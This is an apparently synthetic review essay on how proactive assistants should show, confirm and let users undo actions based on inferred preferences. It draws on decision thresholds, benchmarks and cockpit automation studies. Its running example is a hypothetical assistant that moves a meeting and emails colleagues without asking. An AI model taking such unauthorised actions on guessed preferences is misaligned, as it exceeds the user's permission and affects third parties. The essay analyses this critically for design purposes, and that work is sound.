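# How proactive assistants should explain and let users undo actions taken on inferred preferences

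## What it means to act on an inferred preference

A proactive assistant is software that acts or makes suggestions without being asked. It might move a meeting, order a replacement filter or turn the heating down because its records suggest the user wants this. It is then acting on an inferred preference, which is a conclusion about what the user wants that the user never stated. Such conclusions are sometimes wrong, and the user may not find out until after the assistant has acted. Designers therefore have to decide how the assistant shows its guess, how the user corrects it, and how much of the action can be undone. These are problems in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and they long predate the assistants now on sale.

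Researchers disagree about what counts as proactive. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), which compares a voice agent with remote sighted helpers, includes any initiative an artificial agent takes without an explicit prompt, even a timely remark in the middle of a conversation. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a narrower definition. The software must introduce something that its current instructions do not already contain, such as a new goal, a moment to act or a commitment to some outside action. It must have been able to stay silent or do something else. It must also base its choice on its estimates of the user's aims and of the consequences, and aim for a benefit the user would endorse. A learning thermostat such as the Nest meets this definition because it draws up a heating schedule from its owner's past adjustments, while a timer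 does not, because its owner set the time in advance. The narrower definition is more useful here because people who wrote a rule themselves have less need of an explanation when it takes effect.

### From observation to response

Suppose an assistant has access to its user's calendar and email. The user declines a Friday meeting two weeks in a row, and the assistant infers that she wants Fridays free. When a colleague schedules a meeting for the next Friday, the assistant moves it to Monday and emails the new time to the other attendees.

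The sequence starts with two recorded declines. Each is an observation of what the user did or said, and barring a software fault it is not in dispute. "She wants Fridays free" is an inference, and it is open to dispute because the declines also fit other explanations. She may have had two dental appointments, disliked the person who called both meetings, or decided that she wasn't needed at either one.

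*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between facts that software extracts from what a user wrote and conclusions it then derives from those facts, which the user never wrote. In the paper's example, a woman asks a chatbot to help with an email requesting sick leave, without mentioning her position at work or her relationship with her manager. A language model can plausibly infer both, and something about her health, from general knowledge of workplaces. An illustration of the paper's tool shows one such conclusion, that a user may feel pressure to work while sick, with a confidence of 78%. A system's user model is the full set of observations and inferred preferences it holds about one person.

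*Deep Personalization* (2026) classifies the ways assistants learn preferences by how much the user has to do. Some systems ask directly, by having the user compare two options or demonstrate a task. Others infer preferences from ordinary use, such as the user's edits to a draft or general activity on the device. The Friday assistant works in this last way. The user didn't know that by declining a meeting, she was also giving the assistant information about her preferences for the week.

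Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant starts from a 10% chance that its user wants Fridays free, and the user then declines two Friday invitations. If people who want Fridays free decline 80% of such invitations and everybody else declines 20%, each decline multiplies the odds by four. Two declines take the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%, so the assistant would still be wrong about more than one such user in three. This calculation also assumes that the declines are independent. If both had the same cause, such as a short course of physiotherapy, the second would add almost no evidence, and the probability would stay near the 31% reached after the first.

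Once the assistant has a belief, meaning only a stored conclusion with some degree of confidence, it must decide what to do, if anything. Tang and colleagues give it four options: stay silent, ask, assist with a suggestion or draft that the user can reject, or act. Acting, which is what the Friday assistant did, covers anything that commits resources or changes the outside world.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulated setting for testing such assistants, requires the assistant to get the user's confirmation before acting. The assistant begins in an observing mode with read-only tools, where it can only wait or message the user with a proposal. If the user accepts, it carries out the task alone and reports when it has finished or found the task impossible; if the user refuses, it goes back to observing. Under this design, the Friday user would have seen a question about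 moving the meeting before any colleague got an email, but not necessarily the assistant's reason for asking. Her yes might mean only that Monday suits her this week, and the assistant could still record it as evidence for a belief about her that she has never seen.

After acting, the assistant may tell the user at once, add a line to a log, or leave her to come across the change. If she learns of it, she can accept it or override it. An override is a user's reversal of, or change to, something the system did, so moving the meeting back to Friday and moving it on to Tuesday are both overrides. If she never notices the change, she has not accepted it, but the assistant's records can look the same as if she had, because in both cases she did not object. If she walks into an empty meeting room on Friday, she has had an automation surprise, which is an event in which automation does something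 its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect.

Such mistakes add up. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) warns that repeated mismatches reduce trust and can lead users to ignore an assistant's suggestions or disable its proactive features. Disabling those features stops the good guesses along with the bad.

### Repairing the action and repairing the belief

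Suppose the user does notice and drags the meeting back to Friday. This is an undo, which restores the state that existed before the action. It fully reverses the calendar change but not the emails, since the attendees have read them and one may have booked something else into the free hour. The emails call for compensation, a second action that offsets the effects of one that can't be undone. Here it would be a message explaining that the meeting is on Friday after all. The attendees will still remember the first message, and they may have gathered from it, rightly or wrongly, that their colleague is trying to get out of Fridays.

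The user has repaired her calendar, but the assistant's inferred preference that she wants Fridays free remains, so next week's meeting may move as well. To prevent that, she needs model correction, which means changing or deleting the inferred preference behind an action so that the action does not recur. She might delete the preference or replace it with a narrower one, such as no Friday meetings after three o'clock. Model correction does not undo changes already made to the calendar, so if she had only deleted "wants Fridays free" on a settings page, this week's meeting would still be on Monday.

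Tang and colleagues list undo among the kinds of feedback that should update a system's beliefs, alongside acceptance, rejection, ignoring and correction. But an undo is ambiguous. The user may have moved the meeting back to Friday because she has no objection to Fridays, or because this meeting mattered enough to give up a free Friday.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that someone who wants Fridays free would restore this meeting 30% of the time, and anyone else 90% of the time. If the user restores it, the assistant's confidence that she wants Fridays free falls from 64% to 37%, still well above zero. If she then declines another Friday meeting, for whatever reason, it rises to 70%, higher than when the assistant first moved a meeting. The user could settle the matter by stating her preference, provided the software gives her somewhere to do so and ranks her statement above the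 pattern in her calendar.

The problem is worse if she never notices the move, because it can lead to preference lock-in, in which a mistaken inferred preference persists because the system's own actions hide or outweigh the evidence against it. If an assistant clears each Friday as invitations arrive, its user has no Friday meetings and no chance to show that she would have attended them. Two months later, her calendar has eight or nine empty Fridays in a row, which look like strong evidence of what she wants even though the assistant produced nearly all of it.

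Correctly inferring a preference does not give the assistant permission to act on it. Tang and colleagues keep permissions in a ledger separate from the system's beliefs, recording which actions the user has authorised, on what, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter the ledger, so behaviour that merely suggests willingness is not enough. The assistant could therefore be correct about Fridays and still have no authority to write to the user's colleagues.

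### Where the question came from

The problem took shape in research on context-aware systems, which change their behaviour according to what they sense about the user's situation, such as place, time or activity. Dey and Häkkilä (2008), in *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, trace the idea to a 1991 essay by the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who imagined computers that adapt to their surroundings and fade into the background. An early working system, the Active Badge of 1992, located office workers by the infrared badges they wore, but a receptionist still decided whether to put a call through to the room where a person was.

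The term "context-aware" first appeared in 1994. That year, *Context-Aware Computing Applications*, by Schilit, Adams and Want, described four kinds of context-aware software. One kind, context-triggered actions, used if-then rules to specify what the system should do in a given situation, without an intermediary such as a receptionist. Such a rule is still close to a timer, because a person has decided in advance which action each situation should trigger.

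Two later papers broadened the idea of context in ways that required systems to guess. *Context-awareness in wearable and ubiquitous computing* (1997) extended it from location to the user's social, informational and even emotional state, none of which a badge can detect. In *Out of context*, Lieberman and Selker (2000) added the user's history and asked how it should affect what happens next. A system that uses a person's history to decide what to do for them is acting on inferred preferences, even if its designers don't use that phrase.

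Bellotti and Edwards soon objected, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), that software often cannot sense or infer the human side of a situation. They pointed out that software can measure a room's temperature but cannot tell when the room is too hot, because the usual setting may feel wrong to someone just back from a jog. An ordinary wall thermostat works despite this limit because it displays its setting and lets anyone change it. If the room is hot and the setting looks reasonable, the owner can work out that the air conditioner is at fault.

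They called this property intelligibility, meaning a system's ability to show users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Their example of a system that lacked it was PEPYS, which recorded activity in a research laboratory, often drew incorrect conclusions about it, and gave the people concerned no feedback. One of the two researchers had taken part in its evaluation and was somewhat surprised to learn that it had been tracking her since before she volunteered.

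Bellotti and Edwards also saw that visibility is of little use without control. Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect infuriated most people they knew, which they attributed more to the difficulty of stopping or correcting it than to its acting unasked. They proposed matching the form of control to the degree of doubt about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system may act, so long as it offers an effective way to correct the result. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask the user to confirm first, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. The Friday assistant should surely have asked, since its confidence was 64%.

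Their essay argues from everyday cases and reports no experiment. Its prediction that systems that rely on clever machine interpretation were "destined to fail" looks too strong now that language models draw plausible conclusions from a sick note. The case for intelligibility does not depend on that prediction, because even a system that guesses better can be wrong, and its users have less reason to keep checking it.

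A 2003 study by Barkhuus and Dey, summarised by Dey and Häkkilä, gives early evidence of what users expected. Three groups considered the same phone applications, each at a different level of initiative. The first group's versions followed the user's settings, the second's reported changes in the situation and let the user decide how to respond, and the third's adapted on their own. Participants preferred the more proactive versions but felt less in control as the initiative rose. They were also unsure how they would know that an application was acting for them, what it was doing, and why. Participants reported each day on how they would have used the applications, some of which did not exist, so the study captures expectations rather than experience. Their three uncertainties still closely match the Friday user's position.

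AutoCorrect's mistakes stayed inside the document until somebody sent it, but personal agents now act through their users' connected accounts. Meta's Muse had drawn more than 10 million account holders in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can send emails and make purchases unprompted. A wrong guess about Fridays can therefore lead to an email to other people or a credit card charge before the user has seen it.

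We need evidence about such assistants to answer three questions. The first is what an assistant should reveal and when. It could show the Friday user the move, the belief behind it, or the two declines that led to the belief, and it could do so before the email goes out, right afterwards, or only if she looks. The second is how the assistant should invite correction, since dragging a meeting back reveals little about the user's reason and a question after every action would wear anyone out. The third is how to keep a wrong belief from persisting when the user says nothing, perhaps because the assistant has already removed the meetings that would have prompted her to speak.

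## Arguments about when to act, ask or stay silent

Bellotti and Edwards argued that software has to defer to its users because it often cannot sense or infer the human side of a situation. They imagined a building that can locate its occupants and receives a request to connect a caller to a woman who is dictating a document. Whether it should connect the call depends on who is calling, whether the document is her resignation letter, and perhaps whether she is wearing a robe. People improvise in such situations, for reasons that no designer can list in advance. The system also cannot rely on users to supply the missing facts, because people are very bad at remembering to update software about their own state, even whether they are free to talk.

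They drew four design principles from this, which apply to the Friday assistant as follows.

1. The system should inform users of what it can currently do and how it understands the situation. The user would know that the assistant can move meetings and that it has concluded she wants Fridays free.
2. It should give feedback both before an action, on what will happen, and afterwards, on what has happened. She would see the proposed move and the email, and later a confirmation of both.
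3. It should disclose who is acting and what they have done, particularly when private information is shared. Her colleagues would know who moved their meeting and, if we extend the principle to present-day assistants, whether a person or a program did it.
4. It should give users control over actions that affect them, whether the system or another person takes them, and defer to users when interests conflict.

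Bellotti and Edwards expected the objection that a system that always defers to users saves them no work and pesters them with questions. They replied that good control depends on how easily users get the outcome they want, which doesn't require consulting them every time.

### How far better inference helps

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 language models could infer people's preferences from their activity logs. The study collected 28 to 44 days of logs from each of 42 people, who also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. With no information about the person, the models guessed 34.8% of the answers correctly on average. With the full log, the average rose to 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. When the models also had a profile of the person and a vague summary of their survey answers, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored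 73.2%.

These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because about half of the logged events were synthetic and the researchers had planted clues to people's preferences in them. But people might not repeat all their answers if they took the survey again, so a perfect score may be impossible.

Judging when to help was also difficult. Participants marked 111 of 254 logged moments as times when they would have welcomed help. At identifying these moments, the best of ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families scored 70.5% on F1, a measure that combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of wanted moments that got an offer. An assistant that offered help every time would have scored 61%.

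In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguished between details that an agent can infer and details that it has to ask about. They gave agents on a simulated phone requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", along with a history of 3,051 events. Past bookings reveal the restaurant, but only the user can supply the size of the party. Giving one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant events instead of no history raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%. The added history barely changed its score on the details it had to ask about, and reduced the share of them it asked about from 34% to 21%.

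This fits Bellotti and Edwards's argument, since a log records habits but not the size of tomorrow's party. Ning and colleagues built their tasks so that certain details could not be determined from the history, so the result doesn't measure how common such details are in ordinary life. It does show that an agent with a long history can become worse at recognising what the history leaves out. A proactive assistant also faces uncertainty about whether the user wants a table at all. The user in these tasks had asked for one, whereas the Friday user had asked for nothing.

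Better inference therefore reduces wrong guesses but does not eliminate them, so an assistant still needs a rule for deciding when a guess is good enough to act on.

### Horvitz's threshold for action

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed that software decide whether to act, ask or wait based on how likely the user is to want its help. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that helped Microsoft Outlook users schedule meetings mentioned in their email. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it couldn't determine the day and time,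 it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Horvitz preferred a program that does less but does it correctly to one whose mistakes users must undo.

He assigned a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may act or not and the user may want the service or not. Two differences between these values settle the choice. Let B be the benefit of a wanted act, compared with doing nothing when the user wanted it. Let C be the cost of an unwanted act, compared with doing nothing when she did not want it. If p is the probability that she wants it, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting therefore beats silence when

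pB > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user gains 1 when the assistant moves a meeting she wants moved and loses 9 when it moves one she wanted to keep. The threshold is then 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. The Friday assistant was 64% confident, so moving the meeting would leave her worse off by 2.6 on average (0.64 × 1 − 0.36 × 9 = −2.6).

Bellotti and Edwards matched the form of control to the degree of doubt. Horvitz's rule also takes account of the stakes, so two equally probable errors can call for different behaviour. If a guess has a 64% chance of being correct, the assistant may act when the harm from a mistake is less than about 1.8 times the benefit of a correct guess. That could be true of opening a calendar but is unlikely to be true of emailing six colleagues. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast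 between opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be.

The values also change with the user's situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating deeply on something else, and missing help is worse when they are in a hurry. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut timed its offers by message length. Microsoft's guidelines for designers also recommend timing interruptions by the user's current task. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz reports no trial of whether the program made people better off, so the paper supports the rule's logic more than its practical benefit.

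### How undo and notice change the threshold

A mistake does less harm if the user can notice and undo it. If she always notices an unwanted move, and the trouble of reversing it counts as 1, then C falls from 9 to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The Friday assistant, at 64%, would then do better to move the meeting than to do nothing.

But an undo button doesn't help someone who doesn't know that anything has changed. If she notices only half of the unwanted moves, her loss is 1 for each move she notices and still 9 for each one she misses. The expected loss from a mistake is then 5, and the threshold is 5/6, or 0.83.

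| Share of unwanted moves the user notices | Expected cost of a mistake | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.90 |
| Half | 5 | 0.83 |
| Nine in ten | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| All | 1 | 0.50 |

If people notice half of the mistakes rather than none, the threshold falls by only seven points. Most of the reduction comes when people are close to certain to notice. The ability to undo an action therefore justifies little extra autonomy if people don't notice the mistake. The field studies of thermostats and smart homes below address how often they notice.

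Notices also burden the user, whether or not she wanted the move, but the burden can be small compared with the benefit. If reading a notice counts as a loss of 0.1 and she never misses one, the threshold for acting is 0.55, compared with 0.90 without notices.

These figures assume that the undo reverses everything, but it can't take back the email to her colleagues. If the confusion from that email adds 2 units of harm, even a mistake she always catches does 3 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 0.75. The assistant is at 64%, so it should then leave the meeting alone. The harm also depends on when she notices the mistake, because undoing it may cause almost no trouble on Monday afternoon but a good deal on Thursday, after a colleague has filled the free hour.

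### When asking is better

Asking first prevents unwanted actions but takes some of the user's attention. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit if she does, C the harm if she doesn't, and k the burden of being asked. If she answers correctly and in time, and the assistant acts only when she says yes, asking is worth pB − k on average. Acting without asking is worth pB − (1 − p)C, and staying silent is worth zero. Asking is therefore better than acting without asking when k is less than (1 − p)C, the expected harm that the question prevents, and better than staying silent when k is less than pB, the expected benefit that silence would forgo.

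For the Friday assistant, with B at 1 and C at 9, asking is better than acting if the question's burden on the user is below 3.24, and better than staying silent if it is below 0.64. A quick question with a burden of 0.1 is well below both limits, and asking is then the best choice for any probability between 10% and about 99%. Horvitz described this two-threshold arrangement, in which the assistant stays silent below the lower threshold, acts above the upper one and asks in between.

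Reliable undo narrows that range but leaves it wide. With C at 1, asking a question that puts a burden of 0.1 on the user is still best between 10% and 90%. At 64%, asking is worth 0.54 and acting 0.28. The threshold of 0.5 for a fully reversible move therefore marks only where acting becomes better than silence, and a question with a small burden may be better than both. If the user is working against a deadline and the burden rises to 0.4, asking is worth only 0.24, so the assistant should move the meeting and tell her.

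An assistant can't assume that the user will answer its questions. LookOut's questions timed out after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. An unanswered question takes up the user's attention for no benefit, and the assistant shouldn't treat the silence as a yes.

Current agents ask too little by default. The seven that Ning and colleagues tested asked for at most 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, but then guessed. When the researchers added a step for clarifying the task before starting it, Claude Sonnet 5 went from asking for 26% of those details to asking for 85%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. A language model played the user in these tests and doesn't tire of questions, so the task success scores don't account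 for the burden that unnecessary questions would put on a person. The tests also left out the GPT-6 models, which did best in *JARVIS-Bench*.

People differ in how much a question burdens them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* reports that users often prefer to confirm an action before the assistant takes it, but vary in how much initiative they want it to take. If a user states a rule such as "Always ask before purchases over $50", the assistant doesn't have to estimate that burden for every purchase.

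### What the formula leaves out

B and C measure only the effects on the user, but the Friday move also affects everyone she was going to meet. Suppose rearranging their day causes the attendees a total inconvenience of 0.5, whether or not she wanted the move. Counting that inconvenience raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, even when she always notices the move and can easily undo it. If their inconvenience is greater than her benefit, the move is unjustified however confident the assistant is about her preferences. An assistant that learns only from its own user's reactions has no reason to account for these effects on others. This is a good reason to apply Bellotti and Edwards's principles to the people who receive an assistant's messages.

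The formula also treats each question as if it were the only one. One question about Friday is a minor interruption, but the tenth question of an afternoon is likely to be more disruptive than the first, and a user who has had nine may stop reading them. Tang and colleagues address this by setting a budget over time for each kind of cost. Each question then carries an added penalty for the budget it uses. With a limit of two questions a day, the question about Friday has to be worth more than the questions it displaces.

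Staying silent has a higher value than the zero assigned in the simple calculation, because an assistant that waits can still act later. In the previous section's example, seeing the user answer one more Friday invitation herself would raise the assistant's confidence from 64% to 88% if she declined and lower it to 31% if she accepted. Tang and colleagues therefore compare the value of acting now with the value of observing further. They also keep permission out of the calculation, so no value of B, however large, can replace it, though the assistant may still ask for permission.

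Finally, the rule depends on how well p is calibrated. A probability is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and language models' guesses about people can fall well short of that. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted people's next "like" from records of their online behaviour. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 54% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple statistical baseline, and it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 72%. An assistant that trusted such probabilities would often cross a threshold of 0.7 with guesses that were right only slightly more than half the time.

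*PRISM* (2026) shows how this can make a cost-based threshold fail. Its agent offers help when the probability that the user will accept exceeds a threshold set by the costs of a false alarm and of missed help. If the user certainly needs help, the threshold is C/(B + C), with the cost of missed help in place of B. Fu, Tan and colleagues tested several versions on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life, and a panel of language models judged which offers were wanted.

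With an uncalibrated model, a fixed threshold based only on the harm of each kind of mistake caught 39% of the moments when help was needed, and 40% of the model's offers were unwanted. A fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92%, with 28% of offers unwanted. The first threshold was stricter, so a smaller share of its offers should have been unwanted. The model therefore probably ranked its guesses poorly as well as giving them inaccurate probabilities. After the researchers trained it to estimate need and acceptance separately and calibrated the results, a threshold that varied with the estimated need caught 99%, with 23% of offers unwanted. Such a threshold is worth using, but only after someone has checked the model's probabilities against what users wanted.

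### Separating kinds of uncertainty

A well-calibrated 64% estimate that a user wants her Fridays free can rest on different kinds of evidence. It might come from a long record showing that she has kept them free about two weeks in three. Or the assistant might know almost nothing about her and rely on the fact that 64% of people in similar jobs like free Fridays. In *Vision*, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) proposed in October that proactive assistants distinguish such cases by assessing how reliable the probability is, whether the evidence comes from this person or from a group, and whether the remaining doubt reflects missing data or real variation in what the person wants.

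The assistant's behaviour would depend on why it is uncertain. If a long history shows that the user's choices vary, the assistant might take the likelier action, provided it is reversible, and stop looking for a fixed preference that doesn't exist. If it is relying on a population pattern, it might ask about the user's general preference, such as whether she usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches her desk. If it knows her general preference but not her present situation, it might ask whether she is working at the screen right now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it can wait for another reading without interrupting her.

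For a single decision, the source of the uncertainty doesn't change the expected value of acting at 64% confidence. It matters when the decision will come up again, because one answer from the user settles some doubts, while others return every week.

For the fully reversible Friday move, with B and C both at 1, suppose that asking the user causes a loss of 0.5. In any one week the question prevents an expected loss of only 0.36, so it isn't worth asking. If her wishes vary from week to week, that remains true each time. But if she has a settled preference that the assistant doesn't know, a single answer prevents the same expected loss every week, and by the second Friday the total of 0.72 exceeds the loss from asking. The case for asking is weaker if the assistant would have learned just as much from her undoing the move, although an undo is often ambiguous and she may never notice the move.

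An and colleagues report no experiment testing their proposal. They point to related fields, such as activity recognition on wearable devices, where researchers have used the two kinds of uncertainty to choose which examples would best adapt a general model to a new person. Someone can usually establish what the wearer was doing, but a preference is harder to check, particularly after an assistant has acted and removed the choice that would have revealed it.

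To support the method, researchers would first need to show that, after the handful of observations a new user provides, software can distinguish changeable preferences from preferences it hasn't yet learned. A person who has accepted one Friday meeting and declined two might be changeable, or might have a firm rule about which meetings to attend. Researchers would then need to compare the method with an assistant that uses a single calibrated probability and may ask the same number of questions. Without that equal limit, an assistant could look better aligned with its user merely because it interrupted her more. The new assistant should make fewer serious mistakes over weeks of real use, including weeks in which people change their minds. An and colleagues also suggest measuring when the assistant interrupts and how easily users can repair a wrong assumption.

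## Automation surprises in aircraft cockpits

Studies of airline pilots give detailed evidence of how often people miss what automation is doing, even when trained to watch it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported three studies of pilots using the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. This computer can fly an airliner along a stored route from take-off through landing. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit, or use a separate panel to dial in single targets for speed, heading or altitude. The system's mode determines which of these targets it pursues and how. The system has at least five ways to change altitude alone, and it sometimes switches modes without a command from the pilot.

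### What surprised the pilots

For the first study, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The respondents had flown this aircraft for an average of 944 hours, yet 67% agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 45% that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Surprise was less common among pilots with at least 1,200 hours, but at least a third of them still reported it. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with incidents to report may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more informative than the percentages.

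Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. In most of them, the pilot had told the aircraft to climb or descend at a fixed rate. When that rate pushed the airspeed out of its target range, the system switched to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically.

In another incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to rejoin its planned path. The crew had changed the aircraft's altitude but not the plan in its computer. Similarly, when the user in the Friday example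 drags her meeting back, she doesn't change the assistant's inference about what she prefers.

Even a correction to the stored plan might not reach every part of it. Some pilots entered a slower cruising speed on one page of the computer, but the descent page still held the old speed, and they were surprised when the aircraft accelerated at the start of the descent.

For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions of about three hours each. Pilots mastered the basics within the first few sessions. After that, their errors and questions were mostly about how the system worked internally, including which modes were available and what made them change. Pilots could often describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off but struggled to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

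### Testing pilots in the simulator

The third study tested these weak points directly. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers built events and questions into the flight to reveal whether pilots knew what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

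Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on less familiar ones.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
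| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |

The omission in the first row matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the throttles move forward again. One of the four pilots who gave the full answer at once thought disconnection was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. These answers measured what pilots knew, but a pilot in a real aborted take-off might have felt the throttles move and held them back.

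Sarter and Woods cut the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway during the final descent. The related symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice a problem, even though they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that the absence of a symbol may be a poor way to signal a problem. An assistant that moves a meeting out of Friday leaves the same kind of cue, an empty slot in the calendar.

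Some pilots also treated the system as they would a colleague. They entered a new target and expected the aircraft to act on it, but forgot to activate a mode that would make it do so. Five of the six trainees made this mistake at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the system, and some pilots had been unaware of theirs. One commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

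Mode errors and surprises still occurred with newer automation. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) studied pilots of the Airbus A-320, one of the most automated airliners of its day, in simulated full flights. There also appeared to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that this might be because the system acted more independently and its parts were more tightly linked.

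That change matters for proactive assistants. Misunderstanding a simple device usually causes harm only after the person does something wrong, but a device that acts by itself can also cause harm when the person doesn't know there is anything to stop and so does nothing.

### How a mode error unfolds

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its operator doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The operator's understanding of the system's current state then becomes outdated. Crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays.

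The crash of an Airbus A-320 at Bangalore in 1990 shows how quickly this can happen. Sarter and Woods reconstructed the mode error as follows.

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the pilot had set earlier. The automation responded by entering a mode for capturing that altitude.
2. The pilot, apparently unaware of this, selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was in the capture mode, the selection also activated a further mode, open descent.
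3. Open descent reduced the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits stored for the flight. Without engine power, the aircraft could maintain its selected speed only by descending too steeply.
4. The cockpit display indicated the new mode. But the pilot did not expect a mode change and so may not have been watching for one.
5. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

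The pilot could enter open descent in two other ways, both by pulling a knob. This one required only changing the target, and worked only during altitude capture. The same input could therefore have different effects a few seconds apart.

A learning assistant can create a similar trap. The Friday user in effect switched the assistant from watching to acting by declining a second invitation, without knowing that it could switch.

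### Why surprise is a failure of coordination

A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Woods and Sarter therefore regarded automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and automation. They rejected "pilot error" as an explanation and thought blaming the designer would achieve just as little.

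They compared the automation with a good human colleague. A co-pilot struggling to hold the aircraft steady, perhaps because of ice on one wing, would mention it. Automation can compensate silently until it nears its limits, leaving the crew to take over late and unprepared.

The simulator results partly support their view. Individual carelessness is unlikely to explain why 16 of 20 professionals left out the same step. But poor training could explain it as easily as poor displays, and the 1993 studies did not compare displays. The studies are stronger evidence that pilots lost track of the automation than of which remedy would work best.

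Later accident records show that the problem persisted. In the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), specialists from industry, research and the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed 26 accidents and found mode selection errors cited in 27% of them. The working group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, so this figure does not apply to aviation accidents in general. Sarter and Woods were both members of the group, so the report is not fully independent support for their work.

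Some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change, but records from observers on ordinary flights showed that even correct callouts and cross-checks didn't fully protect crews from confusion. Crews avoided confusion by working out in advance what a mode would make the aircraft do. Several airlines told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that they had stressed modes too much, at the expense of the flight path. A notice that an assistant has "updated your preferences" could fail in the same way, because it reports a change without showing the user which meetings will move.

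### Which lessons carry over to assistants

The Friday user is probably less likely than a pilot to notice an unexpected change, because she has had no training, spends most of her day looking at other things and has never agreed a plan for her Fridays with the assistant. Pilots train on their aircraft, watch its displays as part of their job and follow a plan that they share with each other and with air traffic control. People have similar surprises with home heating, which suggests that the problem can occur even when there is no danger.

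Remedies that depend on training or constant monitoring are thus unlikely to work for the user. In a Boeing survey cited by the working group, 62% of airline pilots said it took them three to twelve months of regular flying to feel comfortable with the flight management system. A user who must remember to read an activity log has to do the kind of monitoring that pilots found difficult even with far more preparation.

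The cockpit studies also leave out the hardest part of the assistant's problem, because they offer no tested way to show users what it has inferred about their preferences or let them correct it. Flight automation follows programmed rules and does not learn its pilot's preferences, so a pilot can study the rules, however complicated, and expect them to hold on the next flight. A learning assistant changes its behaviour as it collects observations, so a user who understood it last month may be wrong about it today. A pilot who knows the mode and the target also knows the automation's goal, but the Friday user could see exactly which meeting will move and still not know that the assistant has inferred she wants Fridays free.

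Like cockpit automation, an assistant should announce changes the user did not command, and the case for doing so is stronger when the user isn't watching. The most important change to announce is the assistant's switch from observing Fridays to clearing them, because every later move follows from it. The message should appear where the user will see it, since an empty space in the calendar is easy to miss.

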